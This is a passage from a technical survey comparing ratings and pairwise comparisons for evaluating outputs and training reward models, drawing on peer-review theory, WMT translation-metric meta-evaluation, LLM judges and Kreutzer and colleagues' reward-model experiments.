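| Lenient rater gets A, harsh rater gets B | 7 | 5 | 2 | A (wrong) |

Always choosing the higher score is right half the time, no better than guessing. But the gap is larger when the higher score is right. Wang and Shah therefore choose the higher-scored output with a probability that grows with the gap $g$, such as

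$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{g}{1+g}\right)$$

This gives 90% for a gap of 4 and 83% for a gap of 2. The method picks B 90% of the time under the first assignment and 17% under the second, so it is right 53% of the time overall.

The proof covers any order-preserving distortion, but the method's advantage over guessing can be tiny, and it can do worse than choosing the higher score when raters are well calibrated. In one simulation, it made about 9% fewer errors than guessing when one rater's scores were shifted upward. When both raters were perfectly calibrated, it made about 25% fewer, while choosing the higher score would have made none. Averaging scores doesn't have the same guarantee in the worst case, however many raters there are, but it works well in the model above, where severity varies randomly.

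The result depends on raters whose scores always match their own rankings. Wang and Shah had peer review in mind and warned that people doing quick online work may not meet this condition. The scores must also be fine enough to separate the outputs. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025) considers raters who agree perfectly on the order but use a few categories with unknown boundaries. Two similar outputs then get different ratings only from a rater whose boundary falls between them. Even without noise, ranking $n$ items can take about $n$ times as many ratings as it would take well-chosen comparisons.

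### Distorted ratings

*Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examines whether ratings or comparisons lead to better decisions. In a contextual bandit, a learner sees a situation, chooses one action and receives a reward, much as a language model sees a prompt and gives one response. The learner in this paper works from a fixed set of past judgments.

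Their raters also preserve the order on average but distort the distances. In one example, the average rating is the square of the true reward, so rewards of 0.1 and 0.2 become ratings of 0.01 and 0.04. The loss from choosing worse actions can then shrink as slowly as $1/n^{1/4}$, where $n$ is the amount of data, so halving the loss can take 16 times as much data. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the loss shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$, apart from a logarithmic factor, so halving it takes at most about four times as much.

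That comparison distorts the ratings but not the preferences. When Ji and colleagues applied the same distortion to both, the advantage disappeared. For two actions with rewards between 0 and 1, they proved that

$$\frac{n_{\text{rate}}}{n_{\text{pref}}} < 0.25\,\sigma^2$$

where $\sigma^2$ bounds the noise in the ratings. Ratings therefore need fewer samples whenever $\sigma^2$ is at most 4, which allows a standard deviation of twice the whole reward range.

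This second result favors ratings partly because of how it models preferences. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, with rewards limited to a range of 1, a judge picks the better action at most 73% of the time, however obvious the difference. Ji and colleagues infer from the practical success of preference-based training that real preferences have less bias and noise than ratings. This is plausible, but their theorems can't confirm it because they are based on assumptions about the bias and noise in each kind of feedback.

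### Why averages can put systems in the wrong order

Averaging ratings can also rank a worse system above a better one. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, show that rounding alone can cause this. Suppose a rater rounds quality up to the next whole number on a 5-point scale. System X always produces outputs of quality 2.9, which get a 3. System Y produces outputs of quality 1.1 half the time and 4.1 the other half, which get a 2 and a 5. Y's true average is lower (2.6 against 2.9), but its average rating is higher (3.5 against 3). Rounding up can reverse the order only when the true averages are less than one point apart, as they often are for competing systems.

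A finer scale reduces rounding, but raters may still use different ranges. If one rater only gives scores from 45 to 55 and prefers X by 10 points, and another uses 0 to 100 and prefers Y by 20, the average favors Y, even though the first rater's preference spans their entire range. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky would fix this by having all raters share the same best and worst points. They think correct and incorrect references can come close to this for translation, but that a story has too many good versions for references to work.

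Comparisons have the same problem, because a system can win most of them and still be the worse choice if it occasionally fails disastrously. The paper proposes asking people to read several outputs from two systems and estimate the chance that one is the better writer. In a test where 90 workers judged stories written by a person and by four sizes of GPT-3, this method recovered all five expected results, while 5-point ratings recovered two.

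The ratings did better than that count suggests. The average rating rose with every increase in model size, though two of the three rises weren't significant. The new method also evaluates systems directly, which may explain much of its success. It doesn't label individual outputs, so it can't replace the judgments used to train a reward model.

### Graded preferences and ties

Letting judges say *how much* better an output is restores some of the missing gap. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, convert graded preferences into numbers, such as 1 for "better", 0.75 for "slightly better" and 0.5 for "same". With a label $z$ for output B, the loss becomes

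$$L = -z\log\sigma(\hat r_B-\hat r_A)-(1-z)\log\sigma(\hat r_A-\hat r_B)$$

With a label of 1, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses' reward scores widens, as in ordinary Bradley-Terry training. With a label of 0.75, the loss is lowest at a gap of 1.1, and with a tie it is lowest at a gap of zero.

Graded labels work if their average over annotators equals the share of people who prefer response B. Liu and colleagues prove that, under this condition, a reward model trained on graded labels is no more prone to fitting noise than one trained on binary labels. But "slightly better" usually describes the size of a difference, and people can unanimously prefer one response over a difference as small as a missing full stop. The paper suggests telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would agree, which requires them to estimate how many people would share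 their preference.

In the experiments, a large reward model supplied the labels. Smaller reward models trained on them had these accuracies on a separate benchmark:

| Labels | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Better or worse | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Better, same or worse | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from allowing ties. On data like the training set, all four kinds of label gave nearly the same accuracy. The simulated labels also satisfied the averaging assumption by design, so the experiment can't show whether human labels would.

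### Is Bradley-Terry necessary?

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, question the use of the Bradley-Terry formula. It suits a tournament in which each player has many matches, but people usually compare a chatbot response only once, which makes it impossible to estimate a separate score for every response. The method works because a neural network learns features that many responses share, and Sun and colleagues prove that it can recover true reward differences under certain conditions.

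They also argue that it isn't necessary, because a reward model only has to put responses in the right order to pick the best one. Their alternative labels each response separately as a winner or a loser and trains an ordinary classifier to predict the label. The reward is the classifier's output before it is converted to a probability. A good response is labeled a loser if it was paired with a better one, much as strong opponents lowered a WMT system's win rate, but random pairing should average this out.

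In more than 12,000 training runs, the classifier usually selected better responses than the Bradley-Terry model did from a set of 500, but Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong. The simulated annotators chose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, so a false assumption about how judges choose can't explain that model's weaker results with noisy labels.

Comparing responses to *different* prompts also improved the reward models, especially when responses to the same prompt were similar. Ordinary Bradley-Terry training gives each prompt's scores an arbitrary zero point, and such comparisons would help align these across prompts. However, the simulated annotator already had a score for every response, whereas people may find it much harder to compare a recipe with a poem.

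### What to measure before choosing

A designer first needs to know how noisy judgments are in each task, which repeated judgments or pairs with known answers can reveal. The designer also needs to know how much raters differ in severity, which requires several raters to score the same outputs.

As a rough guide, the differences within and between judges in Graham and colleagues' fluency data imply a standard deviation of about 12 points for the noise in one rater's scores and about 22 for the spread between raters, if both are normally distributed. With those figures, two outputs that truly differ by 10 points would be ordered correctly 72% of the time if one rater scored both, and 61% if a different rater scored each. The contrastive ESA annotators who saw one output at a time had noise of about 9 points and a spread of about 15, almost the same ratio.

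Some of that spread comes from differences in taste, and standardizing the scores helps separate these from differences in severity. Standardizing raised agreement only slightly among Kreutzer and colleagues' students, so severity seems to explain little of their disagreement. For translation, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) released nearly 140,000 segment annotations by multiple professionals in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, which researchers could use to make estimates before starting a new study.

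The third quantity is the time each judgment takes, including reading. In the one-unit example, picking the winner took nine comparisons or six pairs of scores, so comparisons save time only if each takes less than two thirds as long as scoring both outputs. For estimating the gap, the threshold is about half as long. Shah and colleagues' workers finished the comparison tasks in 44% to 73% of the time that scoring took, but those items were mostly short. The saving could shrink with long outputs, as it could for best-worst scaling.

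A designer can also collect both kinds of judgment. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) treats ratings and comparisons as noisy measurements of the same hidden quality, with one noise level for ratings and another for comparisons, and chooses which to request as the evaluation proceeds. It uses the same noise levels for all evaluators, so differences in how harshly they rate count as extra noise in the ratings.

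## How are automatic translation metrics tested against human judgments?

An automatic translation metric does much the same job as a reward model, since both predict how people would judge an output. Researchers test a metric by comparing its scores with human scores, a process called meta-evaluation. WMT does this every year. It has changed its measures of agreement several times because some of them gave high scores to poor metrics.

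### The procedure

Once annotators have scored the competing systems' translations, each metric scores the same translations without access to the human scores. Some metrics, such as BLEU and chrF, compare the translation's wording with a human reference translation. chrF does this by counting shared sequences of characters. BERTScore and YiSi-1 also use the reference, but they match words by meaning, using a language model's internal representations. COMET is a neural network trained on earlier years' human scores, and CometKiwi is a version that needs no reference. WMT also tests LLM judges.

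The organizers then compare the human scores with the metric's scores at two levels. At system level, they average each system's scores over all its segments and check whether the human and metric averages agree. At segment level, they compare scores for individual translations. A metric that does well at system level can pick the better of two translation systems, but only the segment-level result shows whether it can pick the better of two individual translations.

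### One very bad system

For years, the main system-level measure was the Pearson correlation. If $h_i$ is the average human score of system $i$ and $m_i$ is the metric's average, it is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)(m_i-\bar m)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)^2\,\sum_i (m_i-\bar m)^2}}$$

where $\bar h$ and $\bar m$ are the averages over all systems. A value of 1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising line. Unlike a rank correlation, it takes account of how far apart the systems are. However, a single outlier can distort it, as Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, point out with reference to work by Mathur and colleagues from 2020. Here is an invented example:

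| System | Human score | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 73 |
| B | 81 | 72 |
| C | 82 | 71 |
| D | 83 | 70 |
| E | 40 | 30 |

The metric ranks the four good systems in the reverse of the human order, and its correlation with the human scores for those four is −1. Adding System E raises the correlation to 0.99, because E is so far from the others that it contributes 80% of the sum in the numerator.

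Pairwise accuracy avoids this problem. It is the share of system pairs that the metric puts in the same order as people do, so an outlier counts no more than any other system. In the example, the metric gets the four pairs involving E right and the other six wrong, for an accuracy of 40%. WMT used this measure from 2021 to 2023.

### Individual translations and ties

Scores for individual translations are much noisier than system averages. When WMT switched to direct assessment, most translations didn't have enough ratings for a reliable score. The organizers therefore turned the ratings back into comparisons. If two translations of the same source were at least 25 points apart, the higher one counted as the winner, and closer pairs were dropped. They then calculated a version of Kendall's tau,

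$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs on which the metric agrees with the human preference and $D$ is the number on which it disagrees. This removed many pairs whose order was probably noise. It also removed the closest pairs, which are the hardest to judge, and gave metrics no credit for recognizing that two translations are equally good.

Metric developers use similar conversions for training. *LocQE* (2026), which adapts a metric to a company's own translations, makes a preference pair from two translations when their WMT scores are more than one standard deviation apart. But it never uses a translation with a raw score of 98 or higher as the rejected one. This rule keeps excellent translations from being treated as bad examples, and it requires absolute scores because a preference alone doesn't show how good the rejected translation is.

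Ties need special treatment because COMET and similar metrics give scores with many decimal places. They almost never give two translations exactly the same score, even when people do. Deutsch and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2023. Their accuracy measure counts a pair as correct if the metric and the annotators prefer the same translation, or if both call a tie:

$$\text{acc}_{eq} = \frac{C + T}{\text{number of pairs}}$$

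Here $T$ is the number of pairs tied in both the human and the metric scores. Two metric scores count as tied if they differ by no more than a threshold $\epsilon$. A step called tie calibration chooses the $\epsilon$ that maximizes each metric's accuracy.

Suppose people give three translations scores of 90, 90 and 60, and a metric gives them 0.81, 0.80 and 0.62. The metric ranks two of the three pairs correctly but misses the tie. If scores less than 0.05 apart count as tied, it gets all three pairs right. This threshold can't break ties, so it doesn't help an LLM judge that gives a good translation and a slightly better one the same score of 95.

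### How sure is the ranking?

Pairwise accuracy has a different weakness at system level. If people can barely tell two systems apart, a metric that reverses their order loses as much as one that reverses an enormous difference. Soft pairwise accuracy (SPA), which Thompson and colleagues introduced in 2024, also considers how strong the evidence is for each ordering. For $N$ systems it is

$$\text{SPA} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left(1-\left|p^h_{ij}-p^m_{ij}\right|\right)$$

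where $p^h_{ij}$ is a p-value from the human scores and $p^m_{ij}$ is one from the metric's scores. A value near 0 is strong evidence that system $i$ is better than system $j$, a value near 1 is strong evidence for the reverse, and 0.5 favors neither. These are the results for four possible pairs:

| Human p-value | Metric p-value | Pairwise accuracy | SPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | Right | 0.99 |
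| 0.01 | 0.99 | Wrong | 0.02 |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | Wrong | 0.90 |
| 0.45 | 0.01 | Right | 0.56 |

In the last row, the metric has the right order but is far more certain than the human scores justify.

SPA and pairwise accuracy gave nearly the same results in 2025. GPT-4.1 scored 0.849 on both. SPA had the advantage of separating the metrics into 20 statistically distinct clusters, compared with 10 for pairwise accuracy.

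SPA, like Kendall's tau and both kinds of accuracy, depends on which of two outputs or systems scored higher. So WMT's metric evaluations mostly use human scores to compare outputs or systems, even though its annotators have given absolute scores since 2017.

### Metrics with missing information

In 2024, Perrella and colleagues introduced "sentinel" metrics as another way to check the tests themselves. They designed these metrics without information that a good judge would need, so if one does well, the test may be flawed.

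One of them, sentinel-src, receives only the source text. It can't tell a good translation from a bad one, because it never receives the translation. But it can learn which sources are hard to translate, and that is enough to do well if the test mixes translations of different sources:

| | Human score | Source-only metric |
|---|---|---|
| Easy sentence, first translation | 90 | 85 |
| Easy sentence, second translation | 80 | 85 |
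| Hard sentence, first translation | 50 | 45 |
| Hard sentence, second translation | 40 | 45 |

The Pearson correlation over these four invented translations is 0.97, although the metric cannot distinguish the better translation of either sentence from the worse one. WMT now avoids this problem by comparing only translations of the same source, which here would count both pairs as errors.

Sentinel-src also helps to interpret the results of real metrics. It gives every translation of a source the same score, so it is right about a pair of translations only when people also tied them. In the 14 language pairs of the 2025 evaluation that had references, its segment-level accuracy was 0.193, so people must have tied about 19% of the translation pairs. A metric that never tied and guessed at random would get half of the remaining pairs right, for an accuracy of about 0.40. The best real metric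 reached 0.558.

### The 2025 results

These are the scores of some of the 2025 entrants on the same 14 language pairs:

| Metric | Type | System level (SPA) | Segment level (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | LLM judge | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref | LLM judge with reference | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 | LLM judge | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| GEMBA-v2 | LLM judge | 0.811 | 0.533 |
| YiSi-1 | Compares with reference | 0.791 | 0.558 |
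| chrF | Compares with reference | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| COMET-22 | Trained on human scores | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| Sentinel-cand | Translation only | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| CometKiwi-22 | Trained on human scores | 0.526 | 0.484 |

LLM judges were best at ranking translation systems, but simple reference-based metrics were best at ranking individual translations. Claude 4 placed just behind the top group at ranking systems but did worse than random guessing at ranking individual translations.

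The likely reason is that Claude 4 gave many pairs of translations the same score. Such ties hardly matter when scores are averaged over hundreds of segments, but at segment level each one counts as a mistake if people preferred one of the translations. GEMBA-v2's result fits this explanation. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) reports that GEMBA-v2 scores each segment ten times and combines the results. This produces finer scores, and GEMBA-v2 beat GPT-4.1 at segment level despite using the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, though its prompt was also different.

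Sentinel-cand receives the translation but neither the source nor a reference, so it can't check whether the translation kept the source's meaning. Lavie and colleagues were satisfied that both sentinels ranked low overall, but Sentinel-cand still beat all 12 general-purpose LLM judges that the organizers ran themselves, even though those judges could compare the translation with the source.

Nobody has fully explained why the simple metrics did so well. The organizers had chosen unusually difficult texts, longer segments and more languages than before. They also had annotators score only the half of the inputs that the systems had translated most differently, as measured by chrF. This selection may have helped metrics based on wording, because the translations differed more. COMET and related metrics were also at a disadvantage because some translation systems had been trained to score well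 on them.

Reference-based metrics need good references. In five language pairs, annotators ranked the human reference above every system, and in three others they ranked it in the middle. YiSi-1's system-level score was 0.163 lower in the second group than in the first, and chrF's was 0.152 lower, while GPT-4.1's was only 0.030 lower. A chatbot developer couldn't easily use reference-based metrics, since most requests have no single reference answer.

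All the metrics also missed failures that were obvious to people, such as translations into the wrong script or dialect (for example, Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic). The organizers used the F1 score to measure how well each metric identified translations with a human score below 10. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged translations that did score below 10) and recall (the share of translations scoring below 10 that were flagged). For Egyptian Arabic, a second human annotator reached 98% and GPT-4.1 reached 84%. Sentinel-src reached 76% without receiving the translations, because failures were so common that flagging nearly everything gave a fairly high score.

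### Finding the errors

The 2025 evaluation also tested whether automatic raters could mark the same errors as annotators. The best entrant averaged an F1 of 13.5%, based on how many characters its marks shared with the annotators'. A second human annotator averaged 47.5%.

The human average is misleadingly high because, in some languages, many translations were so bad that both annotators marked the entire text. Human F1 reached 93% for English–Maasai but only 12% for English–Japanese, where the best automatic rater scored 10%. People did better than the automatic raters in every language pair with a second annotation, but in several pairs they didn't agree much with each other either.

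Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, found a smaller gap on MQM data from 2023. When any overlap between two marks counted as a match, F1 was 0.51 between people and 0.39 to 0.44 between people and four LLMs. For minor errors, F1 was 0.33 between people and no more than 0.17 for the LLMs. As translation systems improve, minor errors will account for more of the differences between them.

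Stronger models with better prompts have since matched human experts at marking translation errors for at least one language pair. Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompts*, had professional linguists mark errors in 600 English–Russian translations, two for each of 300 source texts. One expert's marks matched another's with an F1 of 45.5%. GPT-5.4 reached 31.3% with an older prompt and 48.7% with a new one that included two carefully annotated examples. Merging the error reports of three models raised this to 52.1%, but they were still worse than an expert at picking the better of two translations (69.3% against 75.3%).

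### When the human scores change

All these tests treat one set of human scores as the truth, so a different metric can score best with a different set. For example, the earlier comparison of crowd and expert scores includes ranks for seven English–German translations from WMT 2020. WMT's original scores and the experts' MQM scores order 13 of the 21 pairs of translations the same way. A metric that agreed perfectly with the experts would therefore have had a pairwise accuracy of only 62% against the original scores, and a worse metric that matched the original scores more closely would have ranked above it.

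Popov and colleagues also tested their raters on five other language pairs, two with MQM data and three with ESA data. In both MQM pairs, their three-model combination found errors more accurately than a simpler prompt based on the ESA guidelines, with an F1 of 39.7% against 36.4% in English–German. The simpler prompt was more accurate in all three ESA pairs, with an F1 of 22.7% against 18.2% in English–Italian.

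The ESA annotators had marked far fewer errors, so a rater that marked many had more of its marks counted as wrong. However, the languages and translation systems also differed, so the protocol may not explain the whole reversal. Annotators using the same protocol can also mark very different numbers of errors, as the two MQM groups in the ESA experiment did.

Some developers now train a single metric to predict scores from different human rating protocols. MetricX-25, a Google metric, was trained on both direct assessment and MQM scores. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) explains that each training example includes a label for the type of score, so the same model can predict either.

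The quality of the annotators also limits how well any metric can appear to do, because even a perfect metric would look poor against bad annotations. On the English–Russian data, ranking translations by the errors marked in WMT's own ESA annotations picked the translation that the experts preferred in only 42.7% of pairs. The annotators marked few errors, which probably left many pairs tied.

### WMT in 2026

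WMT26 tested metrics against contrastive ESA scores, which annotators gave with three outputs on each screen, according to its task description (2026). The segment-level test compared outputs from the same screen, so the same person had judged both translations in each comparison.

Entrants' development data came from ordinary ESA, not the new protocol. One task was to identify translations without errors, which requires a cutoff score. Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, could not know whether the new protocol would change the best cutoff. They therefore chose a prompt whose results changed little when the cutoff moved, even if another prompt scored slightly higher at its best cutoff on the ESA data. Reward model developers face the same choice whenever they change their annotation guidelines.

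Professional translators wrote the 2025 references from scratch, but the 2026 references were machine translations that people had edited or software had selected. A metric that measures similarity to such a reference may give higher scores to the systems that produced it, so chrF and YiSi-1 might not do as well as they did in 2025.

The conference programme on Machine Translate lists the results paper with the subtitle "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators". Small models that anyone can download were therefore competitive as judges.

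An entry by Kim and colleagues shows how an LLM judge can be wrong about human translations. Before the human scores were available, they had GPT-4.1 mini mark errors in the 2026 translations and ranked the systems by those errors. Machine translations edited by people had the best average rank, 1.3, while translations people wrote from scratch averaged 13.3. In the two language pairs that had both, the edited translations ranked first and the from-scratch translations ranked fifteenth.

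Kim and colleagues suggested either that the edited translations were more polished or that the LLM penalized the freer choices people make when they translate from scratch. The second explanation fits the human scores better, since translation from scratch came first in Kanojia and colleagues' analysis, though that analysis pooled different language pairs. If the second explanation is right, a translation model trained on the LLM's scores would probably learn to avoid choices that human annotators like.

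### Do metrics benefit from seeing several translations?

Human annotators judged shared errors more consistently when they saw two translations side by side. Some metrics now receive several translations too. COMET-poly scores one translation but also receives alternatives for the same source. In 2025, the version with two alternatives beat CometKiwi, with 0.626 against 0.526 at system level and 0.506 against 0.484 at segment level. The two metrics were trained on different data, so the alternatives may not explain the whole improvement.

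*PEAR* (2026) provides a better-controlled comparison. Its metric takes two translations and predicts how much better one is than the other. Training penalizes the metric if swapping the translations doesn't reverse the sign of its prediction, which discourages position bias. On WMT 2024 data, PEAR beat metrics that used the same training data and underlying models but scored one translation at a time.

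For LLM judges, a second translation helps with ranking but not with finding errors. Popov and colleagues gave three LLMs either one translation or two at a time and asked for a separate error report on each. They did the same with native Russian speakers who had no formal training in translation. These are the results for those annotators and for Gemini 3 Flash:

| | Expert-marked errors found | Marks that matched an expert's | Better translation picked |
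|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators, one at a time | 31.8% | 46.4% | 65.0% |
| Annotators, side by side | 39.3% | 47.1% | 68.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, one at a time | 38.9% | 49.1% | 68.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, side by side | 32.5% | 53.7% | 73.3% |

When shown both translations, the annotators found more errors, while Gemini found fewer but a larger share of those it marked were correct. Perhaps Gemini mainly marked errors that differed between the two translations and skipped those they shared. That would help it choose the better translation but make its list of errors in each one less complete.

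Gemini improved most at picking the better translation by overall error score. GPT-5.4 improved from 67.0% to 68.3%, only four pairs out of 300, and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed at 65.7%. All three improved at ranking translations on accuracy and fluency separately, and the order of the translations made no significant difference. The experts who supplied the correct answers had also seen the translations side by side, which may have favored judges that did the same.

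### Why a good system-level score is not enough

A metric can rank systems well while being almost useless for choosing between two outputs. Suppose system B's translations are each 2 points better than system A's, and a metric's scores have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 20 points. For one source, the metric scores B's translation higher with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{2}{20\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 53\%$$

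where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. Averaging over 400 segments divides the noise by 20, so the metric ranks system B higher 92% of the time.

A reward model's scores aren't averaged this way within a single comparison. Many training methods sample several outputs for one prompt and depend on how those particular outputs rank. Random errors may partly cancel over many training steps, though they slow learning, but a constant preference for a certain style doesn't cancel. If a judge gives every output for a prompt the same score, the scores provide no information about which outputs to make more likely.

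A developer who chose a judge by its 2025 system-level result might have picked Claude 4 over YiSi-1, then found that Claude 4 gave many pairs of translations the same score. The system-level result would not have shown this problem, though asking for a finer scale or averaging several scores might fix it.

Even WMT's segment-level test is probably easier than a reward model's task. WMT compares translations from about 20 systems of very different quality, whereas training compares outputs from a single policy, which are usually more alike. If the policy is good, few of them contain serious errors. *North Small Translate* (2026), a report on a translation model made by the company Cohere, observes that once errors become rare, differences in xCOMET scores depend more on the metric's bias toward certain words than on actual errors. xCOMET is a version of COMET that also marks errors.

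A more relevant test would be to sample several outputs from the policy for each prompt, have the same person judge all of them, and count how often the reward model ranks pairs of outputs in the same order as that person. Developers would need to repeat the test as the policy improves, because a reward model that can distinguish good outputs from bad ones may still not distinguish good outputs from slightly better ones.

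## Which kind of judgment trains the better reward model?

Kreutzer and colleagues trained reward models on students' ratings of TED translations and preferences between them, then used those models to improve a translation system. Ratings produced better reward models and a better translation system than preferences did. Later studies with larger models and cleaner data found little difference between the two.

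### 148,000 star ratings

The experiment followed a failed attempt by Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues to train a translation system on ratings from eBay shoppers (*Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, 2018). When a shopper on eBay's Spanish site moved the mouse over a machine-translated product title, the page showed the English original and a five-star scale for rating the translation. The log contained 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles, and half of the titles had five stars.

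Three bilingual annotators rated 1,000 of the titles again. Their average ratings did not correlate with the shoppers' (−0.05). The shoppers had no instructions, and may have been rating the photograph, the product or the whole purchase. But the annotators barely agreed with each other (kappa 0.12), and they weren't always the better judges. One listing offered three varieties of bean seeds: Yellow Berggold, Purple King and Green Top Crop. The translation left "Bean Bush" in English and moved "King" from the purple beans to the green ones. Shoppers gave this translation an average of 1 star, and the annotators gave it 4.66.

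Training on the star ratings changed the system's BLEU score from 28.4 to 28.2, as did training on random ratings. The researchers then trained the system to imitate only the five-star translations, which raised BLEU to 34.4. A random selection of the same size raised it to 34.2, because the system was learning what product titles look like rather than which translations were good.

Clicks were more useful because when a shopper searched in Spanish and clicked on a product, the search words were probably good words for its title. Rewarding translations for using those words raised the match between titles and searches from 46% to 68%. Most of that gain came from simply training on product titles, since imitating every logged translation reached 63%.

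The failure shows that a large number of ratings can be useless if people aren't rating the output. Because the shoppers only gave ratings, we can't tell whether comparisons would have worked better.

### What the students' judgments taught

For the next study, Kreutzer and colleagues translated TED talks from German to English with two systems, one trained on general text and one adapted to TED talks. They kept 400 pairs of translations that were similar in length but very different in quality, as measured by chrF. To test consistency, they repeated 200 of the 800 translations in the rating task and 100 of the pairs in the preference task.

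The researchers trained one reward model by regression on the standardized ratings and another with the Bradley-Terry loss on the preferences. Each model then scored 1,314 new translations. The researchers compared these scores with translation edit rate (TER), which measures how much editing a translation needs to match the human reference. Lower TER is better, so a good reward model's scores should have a strong negative correlation with it.

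| | Ratings | Preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 16 | 14 |
| Agreement between students (alpha) | 0.231, or 0.282 standardized | 0.239 |
| Agreement with own earlier answers (alpha) | 0.401 | 0.509 |
| How easy students found the task (1 to 10) | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Reward model's rank correlation with TER | −0.219 | −0.131 |
| BLEU after reinforcement learning | 28.1 | 27.8 |

Students were more consistent with themselves when comparing, but the difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.16). They also found comparing slightly easier. They disagreed most about pairs that differed by only a few words. In one such pair, the translations said that pension plans "offered the people something" or "offered people anything" between two and 59 funds. The average preference matches an 8–6 split. But all the students preferred a translation with "multicellular communities" to one with "multi-tent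 communities".

Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence later cited the study in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) as evidence against the belief that comparing is easier than rating. They reported agreement of 0.51 for ratings and 0.39 for preferences. Those figures exclude the students who were least consistent with themselves, and the cutoffs differed between tasks, keeping 8 of the 16 students who rated but only 5 of the 14 who compared. Excluding the most disputed translations instead gave agreement of 0.35 for preferences and 0.32 for ratings. It is safer to conclude that neither task was clearly more reliable.

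In the reinforcement learning step, the translation system produced five translations of each sentence and the reward model scored them. The starting system had a BLEU score of 27.0. Training on the students' ratings without a reward model raised this to only 27.5, because the system learned nothing about translations that nobody had rated. A reward model can score any translation, which explains why 800 rated translations were enough for a gain of 1.1 points. With a perfect reward, calculated from the reference translations, the system reached 32.5.

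### How far to trust that result

Ratings had an advantage of 0.3 BLEU points. It was consistent over three training runs, but several features of the experiment could have produced it.

The regression model learned from 800 individually rated translations, while the Bradley-Terry model learned from the same translations arranged in 400 pairs. Each rating gave the regression model a separate training target.

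Human judgments were also a small part of the training data. To keep the networks from memorizing so few examples, the researchers added 90,000 machine translations with BLEU scores in place of human ratings, and drew 80% of the training batches from them. For the Bradley-Terry model, they turned the BLEU scores into preferences. The paper reports no reward model trained on these added translations alone, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the students. Replacing the students' judgments with BLEU scores for the same translations gave nearly identical results, 28.2 for ratings and 27.8 for preferences.

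The correlation with TER also favored ratings, because it ranked translations of different sentences together. As explained earlier, comparisons determine only the differences between scores for the same input. Here is an invented reward model that always prefers the better translation of a sentence:

| | True quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Easy sentence, better translation | 90 | 2 |
| Easy sentence, worse translation | 80 | 1 |
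| Hard sentence, better translation | 50 | 6 |
| Hard sentence, worse translation | 40 | 5 |

Suppose a reward model trained on rankings scores two translations of each of two sentences. It orders each pair correctly but scores the two worst translations overall above the two best. Its rank correlation with quality is −0.6, even though it picks the better translation both times. In reinforcement learning, Kreutzer and colleagues subtracted a running average of rewards for earlier sentences from each new reward, so rewards that weren't comparable between sentences could have added noise to that training too.

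The choice of pairs may have had the opposite effect. Large differences in quality are easy to see side by side, which should have helped the students who compared, but they are also easy to record on a five-point scale. Comparisons could add more when translations are similar, because ratings often tie. Outputs of a single policy are usually similar, and the experiment can't show which effect would be larger for them.

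Finally, no people judged the improved translations. The study scored them only by comparing them with reference translations, using BLEU and the other two metrics. Its reward models were also small networks built on word representations, whereas today's start from language models that already capture much of what makes writing good. The study is good evidence that ratings can work, but it only weakly supports the claim that they generally work better than rankings.

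### Both kinds of judgment on the same responses

Wang and colleagues compared the two kinds of judgment using larger models and better-matched data. Their annotators rated and compared the same chatbot responses, and always saw both responses together. The study therefore tests whether to ask for ratings or comparisons, but not whether to show annotators one response or two.

The researchers had three to five annotators compare each pair and kept the three most similar answers. They then dropped pairs on which even those three were far apart, and pairs whose average rounded to zero. This left 7,118 pairs from about 10,000 prompts. Agreement (weighted kappa) rose from 0.489 to 0.878, but removing the answers that disagreed almost guaranteed a rise.

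They then trained reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter language model and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts with one better and one worse response to each. One version of the Bradley-Terry loss ignored the strength of the preference. Two others used it, with $m$ equal to 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better":

$$L_{\text{margin}} = -\log\sigma(\hat r_c-\hat r_r-m) \qquad\qquad L_{\text{scaled}} = -m\,\log\sigma(\hat r_c-\hat r_r)$$

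Here $\hat r_c$ and $\hat r_r$ are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. Suppose the chosen response is labeled "much better" and the reward model scores it 1 point higher than the rejected one. The ordinary loss is 0.31, the margin loss is 2.13 and the scaled loss is 0.94. The margin loss strongly favors a gap of more than 3. The scaled loss has the same effect as including the pair three times in the training data.

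| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Bradley-Terry, winner only | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry with margin | 91.5 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 |
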